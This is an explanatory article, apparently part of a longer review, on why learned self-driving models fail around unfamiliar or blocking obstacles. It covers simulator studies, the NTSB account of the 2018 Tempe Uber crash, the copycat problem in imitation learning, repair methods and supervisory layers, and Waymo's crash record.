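TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++ that also has radar, came closest to the ideal among the learned models. As the gap narrowed, it began to fail at 2.84 metres and no longer tried to drive through at 2.82. SimLingo and BridgeDrive tried to drive through every gap, including the completely closed one. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres.

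SimLingo nevertheless had the highest driving score on the blocked gaps. A car that correctly stops can't finish the route, so if it stops 40% of the way along, it scores 40 even with no infractions. A car that forces its way through and finishes scores 50 if the penalties halve its result. Forcing a way through doesn't always help, since BridgeDrive also never stopped and had the lowest score. The problem affects Fail2Drive less because it removes a full blockage after a minute and also counts successes.

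Bulat and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, decision accuracy, which averages the share of passable scenes in which the model passes cleanly and the share of blocked ones in which it stops. Over this test and two others, in which the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic, the expert got 0.74 and TFv6 0.60. SimLingo got 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26, well below the 0.5 that a car would get by always stopping. Most of the learned models did badly at the left turn. In 29 runs where the gaps between oncoming cars were too short, the expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times, BridgeDrive three times and the others never.

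TransFuser++ stopped every time for a gap closed by parked cars, but it scored zero at Fail2Drive's wall. Parked cars are common in its training data and walls across the road are not, so whether it stops may depend on what is blocking the way. The two scenes also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

In the same study, SimLingo needed a gap of 3.38 metres to pass cleanly between parked cars, but only 2.44 metres when a vending machine and street barriers formed the gap. HiP-AD needed more room between the machine and barriers (2.85 metres) than between the cars (2.51 metres). Differences this large suggest that the models were responding to more than free width.

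Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot and found that retraining can make it better at getting through gaps but worse at stopping when they are blocked. The original version stopped at all 15 blocked gaps between stacks of cartons but got cleanly through only 11 of 35 passable ones. After further training on examples from other aisles, one version got cleanly through all 35 passable gaps but drove into the stacks in all 15 blocked runs.

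### Fourteen objects in one place

The study's "identity ladder" comes closest to a pure test of whether an object's type matters. The researchers placed 14 objects, one at a time, so that each reached half a metre into the lane and left about eight metres of free road. The objects included a traffic cone, a mailbox, a dog house, a trampoline, a barbecue grill, a cardboard box and a playground slide. Six drivers, including the expert, encountered each object three times. The test did not include PlanT 2.0.

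All six drivers passed 12 of the objects cleanly in every run, and four of them also had no trouble with the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair. TFv6 would not pass either of these in two runs out of three, although it had plenty of room. BridgeDrive twice waited so long at the vending machine that it ran out of time.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Fail2Drive, where most models hit unfamiliar things, because the tasks are very different. Fail2Drive's custom obstacles block the lane, while these objects only reach into its edge. A car 1.84 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 83 centimetres to spare on each side, so it could pass an object half a metre into the lane without detecting it. A clean pass may therefore show that the object didn't disrupt the model's driving, without showing that the model recognised it as an obstacle. The playground slide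 fits this reading, since the drivers passed it easily at the edge of the lane, while a car in the Fail2Drive footage hit one in the middle of the road.

The number of runs is also small. A model that failed with a given object 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. TFv6's four refusals in 42 runs suggest that the object itself can change a model's decision, but Bulat and colleagues say more runs would be needed to confirm this.

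### How far the results carry

All these results come from simulation. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and its physics can go wrong. Of 23 objects that Bulat and colleagues considered for the identity ladder, seven tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. CARLA's runs aren't repeatable either. The same model in the same scene with the same settings scored 53.7 in one run and 32.2 in another, because the simulation diverged after a collision. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The collapses in performance at the wall and the custom obstacles are too large for this variation to explain.

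The models are small by industrial standards. PlanT 2.0 trained for about six hours on two consumer graphics cards, and SimLingo's image-and-text model has about a billion parameters. A company with millions of miles of real driving has far more varied data, so its cars may not rely on the same shortcuts. Academic systems are also improving. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) raised SimLingo's success rate on the changed routes from 55% to 66% with further training. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports its largest gain in success on new behaviour and its lowest scores on steering round unfamiliar obstacles.

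The rule-based expert succeeded on 95.3% of Fail2Drive's changed routes and 97.0% of the ordinary ones, so nearly all of the changed routes can be completed. This doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better than networks, because the researchers had extended the expert's rules to cover these scenes, and the expert gets exact positions from the simulator.

Bulat and colleagues tested the same expert in scenes it had not been prepared for. When a vending machine stuck out 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane, leaving enough room to pass, the expert hit it in all 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's driving, also hit it every time. HiP-AD got past cleanly in 20 runs.

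## Whether the failure lies in seeing or in acting

A driving system that hits an obstacle may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and driven on. Engineers need to know which happened before they choose a remedy, because better sensors and more labelled pictures can help only in the first case. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw signs of the second at blocked roads, both in a lidar-equipped model and in a planner given exact positions.

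A system can also fail between seeing and acting, by mispredicting where an object is going. Such errors were a major cause of the first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

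The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 71 km/h |
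| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
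| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, nearly five times the distance the car needed to stop. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, but that error alone did not have to be fatal, because a car should brake for a bicycle too.

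The classification mattered because the software predicted an object's path by combining its previous positions with a typical goal for that type of object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the woman as a new object. Once a classification had lasted long enough to build up some position history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary because they had no goal.

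A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, in the 2.6 seconds between the first lidar detection and the first "bicycle" label. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was crossing.

Even the right label might not have been enough. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The situation was foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside marked crossings.

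A map of occupied space would not have been enough by itself either. The car needed to predict that the woman would enter its lane, because she was not in it until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

### The delay before braking

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms could make it brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the system did not warn the operator when the second began.

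After the delay, the system could brake hard, at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only to prevent the collision entirely, not just to make it less severe. Since it could no longer avoid the woman within that limit, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

Removing the delay alone would not have made the car safe. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h, roughly 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 30 km/h. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been around 50 km/h. The car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop in 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. These rough calculations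 suggest that the braking limits mattered as well as the delay.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for five of the last six seconds, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named the probable cause as her failure to watch both the road and the driving system.

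The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were that the woman crossed there while under the influence of drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

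Uber had also disabled City Safety, the Volvo driver aid that included emergency braking and the animal detector, whenever the self-driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test, the standard car could also avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down significantly before hitting it.

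After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Most of these changes concerned what the car did with its sensor readings, so better sensors alone would have left much of the problem unsolved.

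### Networks that copy their own motion

Investigators could trace the Tempe failure because Uber's software recorded each classification and predicted path. A network that turns camera images directly into a driving path may not produce such a record. Many of these networks learn by imitating human drivers. If they also receive the car's recent motion as input, they can learn to continue that motion instead of responding to the road.

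Suppose a network predicts ten times a second whether a driver is braking, and its input includes what the driver did a tenth of a second earlier. If the driver starts or stops braking four times a minute, a rule that repeats the previous action is right 596 times out of 600. But when that rule controls the car, it never starts braking, because there is no human driver to make the first change.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes this problem at stop signs. A network may learn to stop only if the car is already slowing down, so it drives past the sign when it has to make the decision itself. To prevent this, the researchers hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples.

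Giving a driving network more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two versions of a network to drive in a realistic video game. The version that received the car's past positions was better at predicting recorded driving. But when it drove, it went only about half as far as the other version and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

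The same shortcut can make a car too cautious. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) found that networks had trouble starting again after a stop, because a stationary car in the training data was usually still stationary the next moment. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the general difficulty the copycat problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) still treats it as one of two main challenges in training driving models.

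Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed that a planner might score well without relying much on its cameras. They replaced every camera image with a blank one, and the average error in the planned path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they instead halved the speed reported to the planner, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Almost three-quarters of the driving in the dataset was straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed usually works. The test could not establish whether the planner failed to detect what was on the road or detected it and made little use of it.

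### A model that registers the obstacle

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) separates these possibilities in Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model that NVIDIA offers for research. The model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes an explanation of what it should do, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The model can respond safely to a hazard only if three conditions hold. Its internal representation of the images must contain information about the hazard, the part that generates paths must be able to produce a safe one, and the hazard must influence the path, so that adding it to an otherwise identical scene changes the plan enough. The researchers call it a "perception–action binding gap" when the first two conditions hold but the third does not.

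Researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to create pairs of scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane. At six sites, they tested 144 scenes with obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead and generated several planned paths for the car in each. Of these paths, 58.1% entered the space occupied by the obstacle. At six new sites, the figure was 65.0%.

The researchers then trained a simple program to detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the images. The program gave a scene with an obstacle a higher score than an empty one 99.8% of the time. But when the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, the model still produced at least some paths that ran into it in every scene. At 8 metres, most paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late to avoid hitting it.

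This is strong evidence that the model registered a difference between the scenes, but it doesn't show that the model registered the object as being in the way. The empty scenes had no object anywhere, so the program did not have to distinguish an obstacle in the lane from the same object beside it. Cercola and colleagues also point out that information can be present in a network without the network using it.

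### What the plan responded to

To find out what controlled the plan, the researchers removed one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had relatively more influence on steering. The plan has to depend partly on past motion, because a car can't plan its next few seconds without knowing its speed. The fault is that the obstacle didn't also have enough influence on the plan.

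In another 273 recorded moments, the distance the car planned to travel had a correlation of 0.645 with its speed, but only 0.009 with the distance to a stationary object ahead. This is weaker evidence than the paired scenes, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and the car did not need to brake. A good driver might also have kept the same speed however far away they were.

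The model's written explanations had even less influence on its speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the average planned path became 41 centimetres longer. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the same model. In one example, the explanation switched from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle when the image was changed, but the path stayed about the same. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that this model will drive well.

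### When the model could keep replanning

Cercola and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives. In 24 scenes, they put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five, although gentle braking would have stopped the car in time.

Adding a vehicle might have created an unnatural image that confused the model. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test with a vehicle that was already in the recorded scene, making it either stop or continue as it had in reality. In 24 scenes the model had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. It drove about two metres a second slower than when the other vehicle kept moving, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 scenes. There were no such collisions when the other vehicle kept moving.

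These were ordinary vehicles, not kangaroos or playground slides. Adding stranger objects to the training data would therefore not necessarily fix this problem.

### Repairing the link

Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by starting with random numbers and improving them in small steps. Cercola and colleagues added a penalty to each step without retraining the model:

next version of path = current version + model's step − η × gradient of penalty

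The gradient is the direction in which the penalty increases fastest, and η controls how strongly the correction pushes the path the other way. The main penalty applies when the path goes beyond a safe stopping point:

safe stopping distance = distance to obstacle's centre − half its length − distance from car's rear axle to its front − safety margin

Suppose the obstacle's centre is 20 metres from the car's rear axle, half its length is 2 metres, the car extends 4 metres ahead of the axle and the safety margin is 1 metre. The car should then travel no more than 13 metres. The penalty grows roughly with the square of any distance beyond that, so an 18-metre path gets about 25 times the penalty of a 14-metre path. Other, smaller penalties discourage reversing and jerky driving.

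Given the obstacle's exact position and length, the correction reduced the share of paths that entered the obstacle's space from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites, and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. At the original sites, all the remaining failures were at 8 metres, where a large obstacle left too little room to stop, so braking probably could not have prevented about a quarter of the original failures there. In the stricter closed-loop test, collisions fell from 13 in 24 scenes to none.

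The correction shows that the model could generate safe braking when made to, but it is not a finished safety system. The researchers supplied the exact geometry and kept the correction on throughout the closed-loop test, so the car did not have to decide whether an object required a stop. In the recorded scenes with parked vehicles, the same correction made the plan depend mainly on the vehicles' distance, even though the car could have driven past them.

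### Doing it without exact geometry

A more realistic version estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's representation of the images. At the new sites, a program that summarised the whole image reduced the failure rate from 65.0% to 28.6%. One that preserved where things were in the image reduced it to 11.7%, without shortening the planned path in the 12 empty scenes tested. Much of the information needed to brake was therefore already in the model.

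This version did not work when the researchers moved it from CARLA to AlpaSim. Refitting it to AlpaSim images improved its vehicle detection and distance estimates, but it still had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one moving ahead of the car. A car that braked for every vehicle ahead would be useless in traffic. So the study found a serious failure to act on available information, but a reliable repair still requires better perception, or at least a better way to extract what the model has perceived.

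### What one model can show

All the hazards in the study were simulated, so its percentages do not estimate how often the model would crash on real roads. Recorded driving is a poor substitute for such tests because human drivers usually slow down long before they get close to a stationary obstacle. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of suitable frames in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset.

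Two other models had related problems. Senna, which makes driving decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases with a hazard and 12% without one, although it often described the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed input did change how often it braked. VaVAM, which predicts a path from video and does not receive the car's speed directly, planned fewer paths through obstacles than Alpamayo-1.5. But in closed-loop tests it collided just as often and left the road in most runs, so removing the speed input is not enough to fix the problem.

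*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) also found that several general image-and-text models rely heavily on the car's own speed. When the researchers gave them a false speed, the models scored worse than random guessing on questions about the car's current and future speed. The problem is therefore probably not confined to Alpamayo-1.5, though the models may not all fail for the same reason. NVIDIA has since released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which also uses the car's past motion, but Cercola and colleagues did not test it.

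## Which remedies have improved driving around unfamiliar obstacles

Since Gerstenecker and colleagues released Fail2Drive, several groups have run newer systems on its pairs of familiar and changed routes, so some remedies can now be compared on the same test. A system can score higher on the changed routes simply because it drives better everywhere, so the comparison needs its scores on both kinds of route.

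*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists both for 13 systems. The table combines some of those figures with results from Zhong and colleagues, who developed the training method RoG-DAgger, and from *AutoAgent0*, which adds a supervising layer to existing driving models. The table uses Fail2Drive's combined score, out of 100.

| System | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
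| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23% |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 84.8 | 65.6 | 23% |
| SimLingo with RoG-DAgger | 80.1 | 70.1 | 12% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16% |
| TFv6 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18% |
| BevAD | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | 8% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 71.9 | 57.4 | 20% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 83.1 | 80.1 | 4% |
| BridgeDrive | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 93.5 | 85.5 | 9% |

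A small drop in success on changed routes can also be misleading, because the model may do poorly on familiar routes too. In the test with odd objects in the lane, the RoG-DAgger model succeeded on 30% of the changed routes and 30% of their familiar counterparts.

### Better driving with the same gap

TFv6 drives much better than the older, related model TransFuser++. It scores 10.9 points higher on familiar routes and 7.3 points higher on changed ones, so about two-thirds of its advantage carries over. But it still fails on 29% of changed routes, compared with 7% of familiar ones. Similarly, better image-recognition networks were also more accurate on strange pictures, but they still lost a lot of accuracy on them.

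BevAD has only six cameras, but on changed routes it scores about the same as TFv6, which has lidar and radar. BevAD also beats PlanT 2.0, which gets exact positions from the simulator and scores 64.8. The systems differ in many other ways, but these scores suggest that better measurements alone are not enough.

BLUE controls when SimLingo uses language. SimLingo normally writes a comment on the scene before it plans a path, but it can skip this step. Ling and colleagues tested it with and without comments on the standard Bench2Drive routes. Writing comments improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a very small network that uses SimLingo's internal state to turn the comments on or off from moment to moment. With this addition, SimLingo wrote comments about a fifth of the time, and its success rate on Bench2Drive rose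 from 67% to 76%.

BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive by 4.7 points on familiar routes and 4.0 points on changed ones. Since this did not narrow the gap between the two, the result gives little support to any of the four views.

### Practice on the model's own mistakes

RoG-DAgger had almost the opposite effect. Success rose from 55% to 66% on changed routes, but only from 79.3% to 80.0% on familiar ones.

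SimLingo learned by copying a rule-based expert that rarely came close to a crash. When SimLingo drives, small errors build up and lead to close calls that its training data hardly covers. DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, deals with this by letting the model drive, recording what an expert would do in the situations the model gets into, and training the model on those examples.

Zhong and colleagues simulated the usual expert's plans from moments in the two seconds before a collision. About 30% of the plans still led to a crash, mostly because the expert braked along a fixed path even when there was too little room to stop. Their improved expert also tries shifting the path sideways, in steps of 20 centimetres up to three metres, and keeps the first shift that avoids a collision. In some runs it takes over close to the last moment when it can still find a collision-free plan,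 so the model learns from dangerous but recoverable situations. It also ignores anything outside the model's camera view, because the model could not learn to respond to objects missing from its images.

The combined score rose most on routes that require new behaviour, from 31 to 62. The retrained model succeeded on 80% of fully blocked roads, though its extra training had not included that scenario. In other runs it braked for an animal and drove around a playground slide, neither of which was in its training data. But it succeeded on only 20% of the routes with walls. On routes with harmless things near the lane, its score fell from 87 to 81, apparently because it had become too cautious around roadworks and ran out of time.

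This is good evidence for varied training, but the added variety was in the car's positions and speeds, not in the kinds of obstacle. The result also fits the finding that a model can detect an obstacle and fail to act on it, since practice at braking would help such a model even if its perception stayed the same. Some of the gain may come from the newer image-and-text model on which Zhong's team built its version of SimLingo, because the team compared that version with the published Fail2Drive scores of the original. The two versions did about equally well on Bench2Drive before the extra training, but they might have differed on changed routes.

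### A supervisor with somewhere to go

AutoAgent0 leaves the driving model unchanged and checks its plans. A separate detector uses cameras, lidar and radar to identify what is around the car. Rules then score each path the model proposes, mainly on whether the car would hit something or leave the road. If no path passes, a general image-and-text model picks a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, going round or reversing, and a program calculates the path. If the rules reject that path too, the general model receives the reason and can try again. After three failed attempts, the car brakes.

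The developers added these parts to SparseDriveV2, a six-camera model, one at a time. The figures below average the familiar and changed routes.

| Version | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Plus rules that reject unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Plus better information about the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Plus recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
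| Same, with exact information from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Rejecting unsafe paths cut collisions by almost four-fifths, which strongly supports letting a car stop when it has no safe path. It didn't raise success, because a car that stops and never finds another way also fails the route. The recovery manoeuvres solved much of that problem, but they led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone.

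Success depends heavily on how the system detects trouble. *AutoAgent0* also tested a monitor that slowed SparseDriveV2 when the model's own scores for its possible paths indicated too much uncertainty. On the changed routes in that test, success fell from 52.5% to 32.5% with the monitor. In one run, the warning never lasted for the three updates needed to trigger a response, and the car hit a pedestrian. The AutoAgent0 system, whose rules compare the path with measured surroundings regardless of the driving model's uncertainty, reached 85% on the same routes. These results support measuring the surroundings as much as they support noticing trouble and stopping, and they count against having a car react to its own uncertainty.

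SparseDriveV2 gained lidar and radar along with its supervisor, so not all of its improvement came from supervision. BridgeDrive already had lidar, and with a supervisor its success rate on changed routes still rose from 75.0% to 85.3%, while on familiar routes it barely changed. But the developers had also trained two extra detectors, for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, on about 4,350 simulated frames, and they did not measure how much of the gain came from these.

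The system is also too slow for a real road. One planning step took 0.6 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than eight metres, and consulting the general model takes seconds. These delays didn't affect the test results because the simulator's clock doesn't run in real time.

In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar layer and revised it in stages, using records of its runs on several tests, including Fail2Drive. Gains on Fail2Drive after such revisions are good evidence that engineers can fix problems they have seen, but weak evidence that the layer will handle new ones. The layer also raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 47 on Longest6, which the team kept out of the revisions, but that test covers long drives rather than unfamiliar obstacles.

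### Whether pretraining supplies the concept

Pretraining on language doesn't explain which systems cope with unfamiliar obstacles. SimLingo and Orion both build on models pretrained on text and images, and both should have coped well if that pretraining had supplied a general concept of an obstacle, but SimLingo's score dropped by 23%. Orion's dropped by only 8%, but it had succeeded on just 52% of the familiar routes, and the ones it succeeded on may have been easy. SimLingo still scored well above Orion on the changed routes. BevAD, trained without language, had a smaller drop than SimLingo and a higher score than either.

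Simulated graphics may put these models at a disadvantage, since they were trained mostly on photographs. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of that problem by editing real driving footage. The researchers inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car where the recording vehicle would be half a second to two seconds later, and changed nothing else in the image except to add the object's shadow. An ordinary object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The researchers then compared each model's four-second plan with and without the object.

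Researchers tested four vision-language-action models and two models built on video generators. When a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead, four of the six models produced safe plans at most about two percentage points more often than if they had ignored the person. Alpamayo 1.5 did best, with a gain of 36 points on footage like its training data, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. The vehicles were travelling at no more than 40 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the pedestrian was about 22 metres away, and a vehicle braking hard stops in about eight metres.

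The Alpamayo models usually mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning but mostly failed to act on it. Alpamayo 2, the newer version, gained only 16 points in the same test. With inserted cars, the reasoning itself was often wrong. The two versions correctly described the car as stationary in only a third and a quarter of cases.

General models have a related weakness when they only answer questions. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested three open image-and-text models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, asking about the type of hazard, how soon it mattered and what a careful driver should do. Models that recognised the broad type of hazard did not always answer the more detailed questions well.

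Pretraining seems to help a model choose a way past a blockage. In AutoAgent0, choosing recovery manoeuvres at random gave a success rate of 73%, and having Anthropic's Opus 5 choose them gave 77%. With adjustable manoeuvres and rule-based feedback, Opus 5's rate rose to 83.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did equally well, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B reached 80.5%. In one blocked lane, Opus 5 failed to get past, reversed to make room and then went round on the right. In the same lane, the Qwen model kept misjudging which way was open and hit something. Opus 5 clearly had some usable knowledge of how to handle obstacles, but it also had a checker to correct it and as much time as it needed.

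Theodoridis and colleagues also found that brief retraining can supply much of the missing response. They retrained ReCogDrive, one of the four weak models, on edited scenes, changing only the part that generates its path. It then braked much more for hazards, including objects it had not trained on and hazards in unedited footage, with almost no harm to its ordinary driving. The unchanged part of the model must already have contained enough information to respond to those objects. The result supports both pretraining and varied examples, and it resembles the correction that made Alpamayo-1.5 brake without retraining. But the researchers evaluated only planned paths and did not let the model drive.

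### A trial with a real van

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, put ReCogDrive in a real vehicle. They wanted to teach it to deal with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, so they rebuilt recorded streets in 3D and inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. For every such scene, they made a control scene with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A rule-based expert slowed down near the parked vehicle in both scenes and braked hard only if a pedestrian appeared. After each of five rounds of training, the researchers generated more scenes of the kinds the model still got wrong.

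In simulation, the share of ReCogDrive's plans that avoided the pedestrian rose from 39% to 77%. Most of the gain came from slowing down early. The share of cases in which the model braked harder after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 5% to 19%. In a shorter training run, 94% of plans avoided the pedestrian when the researchers left out the control scenes, compared with 75% when they included them. A test without control scenes would have ranked the model trained without them higher, even though it drove worse. It had learned to brake indiscriminately, and without a pedestrian it covered only 22% of the distance it should have, compared with 67% for the model trained with control scenes.

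For the real-world test, the team used an electric Ford van in an empty parking lot and pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. The model controlled the speed, and a safety driver stood ready to brake. The original ReCogDrive got past safely in one of five trials, and the retrained version did so in four of five. With so few trials, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

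The retrained model was travelling at about 10 kilometres an hour when the dummy appeared, compared with 14 for the original, which gave it 3.6 seconds to react instead of 1.9. It never stopped completely. In the trials without a dummy, its typical lowest speed was 14 kilometres an hour, although the two kinds of trial should have looked the same until the dummy came into view. The difference may be due to chance, or the model may have responded to some other sign of the setup, such as the rope.

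Luo and colleagues also trained a version by letting it drive in the simulator while the expert corrected it. In simulation, this version got past the pedestrian safely 86% of the time, twice as often as the version that succeeded in four of five van trials. But in the van, it succeeded in only two of five. The researchers suspect that it had learned to get the next half-second right at the expense of the rest of its plan.

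Simulation was an even worse guide for LAW, a planner not built on a language model. Before training, LAW barely moved, so it avoided nearly every pedestrian but braked unnecessarily in every control scene. Training cut its rate of unnecessary braking to 0.6% in simulation. LAW never drove the van, but the team tested it on the van's recordings. On those recordings, it braked for the dummy more often after training, but its rate of unnecessary braking was still 100%.

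## What happens on public roads

A few trials in a parking lot can't show how much brittleness matters in ordinary traffic. The best evidence comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. The company must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), America's road safety regulator. The robotaxis crash far less often than human drivers, but they make mistakes that an experienced driver would rarely make, and some of these have recurred after Waymo tried to fix them.

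### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. Its published differences and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
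|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its results. If we treat the human rate as exact, three serious crashes are consistent with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, about 79% to 85%. Figures for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would average only about two over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

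Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison.

The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary across a city, Waymo weights these figures toward the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, since about 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, and it can't yet adjust for the time of day.

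The average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

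Peer-reviewed academic journals have published Waymo's methods, and the company releases its data so that others can repeat the calculations. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions, although her comment appears in an announcement by Waymo (2026). The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

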